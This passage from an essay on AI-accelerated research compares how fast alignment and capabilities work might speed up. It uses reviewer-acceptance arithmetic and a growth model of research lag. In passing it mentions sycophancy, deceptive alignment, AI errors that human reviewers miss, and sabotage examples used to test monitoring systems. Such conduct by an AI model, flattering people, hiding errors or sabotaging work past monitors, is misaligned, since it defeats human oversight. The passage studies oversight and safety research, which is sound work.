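| **Mostly recombines known ideas** | Steering plus self-distillation to reduce sycophancy: AI did this in August 2026 | Applying an idea from economics to the oversight of AI: AI suggests versions and people choose |
| **Needs something new** | The code in the unique games proof: AI did this in October 2026 | Defining deceptive alignment: AI suggests definitions and people choose |

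The examples on the right come from Africa's list of formalisation tasks. Adapting an economic idea to AI oversight is plainly recombination, but Africa expects it to remain slow because someone has to judge whether the result captures the original concern. The code in the unique games proof was new, but a proof checker could confirm that the proof works. If AI's success depended on whether a task was recombination, AI should have done better with the economic idea than with the code.

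Four cases can't establish a rule. Nobody has given AI a fair test on the formalisation tasks, so it may seem weak at them partly because we lack ways to notice success.

Checking matters so much because a reviewer who is usually right can still accept mostly bad ideas when good ones are rare. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 combinations of ideas, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. The reviewer would accept 9 good combinations and 99 bad ones.

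| Change | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Ten times as many proposals | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Twice as many good ideas among the 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Reviewer accepts only 1% of bad ideas | 9 | 10 | 48% |

Generating ten times as many recombinations doesn't make the reviewer any more certain about each one, so a better reviewer helps far more than a better source of ideas. The problem gets worse if Bowkis and colleagues are right that training on human approval produces errors people tend to miss, because reviewers would then accept a larger share of the bad ideas.

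Quantity is more useful in some safety work. Researchers who test monitoring systems need many examples of attempted sabotage, and even mediocre examples can help. AI could contribute a great deal here without combining existing ideas brilliantly, because nobody has to find the one example that solves the problem.

### How a small lag could grow

In one of the forecast's scenarios, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. Two years is a short time in the history of science, but a lot could happen in these two. Lermen's simplest model assumes that AI improves at a rate proportional to its current research ability:

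dC/dt = kC

where C is that ability and k is a constant, so C grows exponentially. Suppose this doubles the pace of capabilities research every six months, and alignment research speeds up in the same way but starts later. The table shows how many years' worth of research each field has done, measured at the original pace.

| Time since capabilities research began to speed up | Capabilities | Alignment, six months behind | Alignment, one year behind |
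|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 10.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 years | 45.4 | 22.9 | 11.8 |

Alignment research is never more than a year behind capabilities research, but capabilities research keeps speeding up. By the end of the third year, a one-year lag amounts to almost 34 years' worth of research.

The delay could grow if people remain necessary for more of the alignment work, as *Automation collapse* suggests. Suppose people must do 5 percent of capabilities research and 20 percent of alignment research, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Capabilities research then speeds up 6.9 times and alignment research 3.6 times. If AI becomes 100 times as fast as people, the speedups rise to 16.8 and 4.8 times. The same improvement in AI helps capabilities research much more because the work people must do limits alignment research sooner.

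Other factors, however, could slow capabilities research relative to alignment research. Capabilities research could run short of computing power while alignment research continues on small models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that trouble with alignment may slow capabilities research directly, because companies can't effectively automate research with unsafe or uncontrollable systems. This slowdown happens only if people notice the trouble, so it offers little protection against the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

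Alignment research also doesn't have to match capabilities research year for year. Griffin points out that people only need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level. In the example above, suppose the solution takes 10 years' worth of alignment research, and AI becomes dangerous without it after 30 years' worth of capabilities research. The solution arrives nine months early if both fields speed up together, but two months late if alignment research is a year behind.

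The forecast suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Even a month could matter, since in this example the solution would arrive in time if the lag were cut from twelve months to nine.
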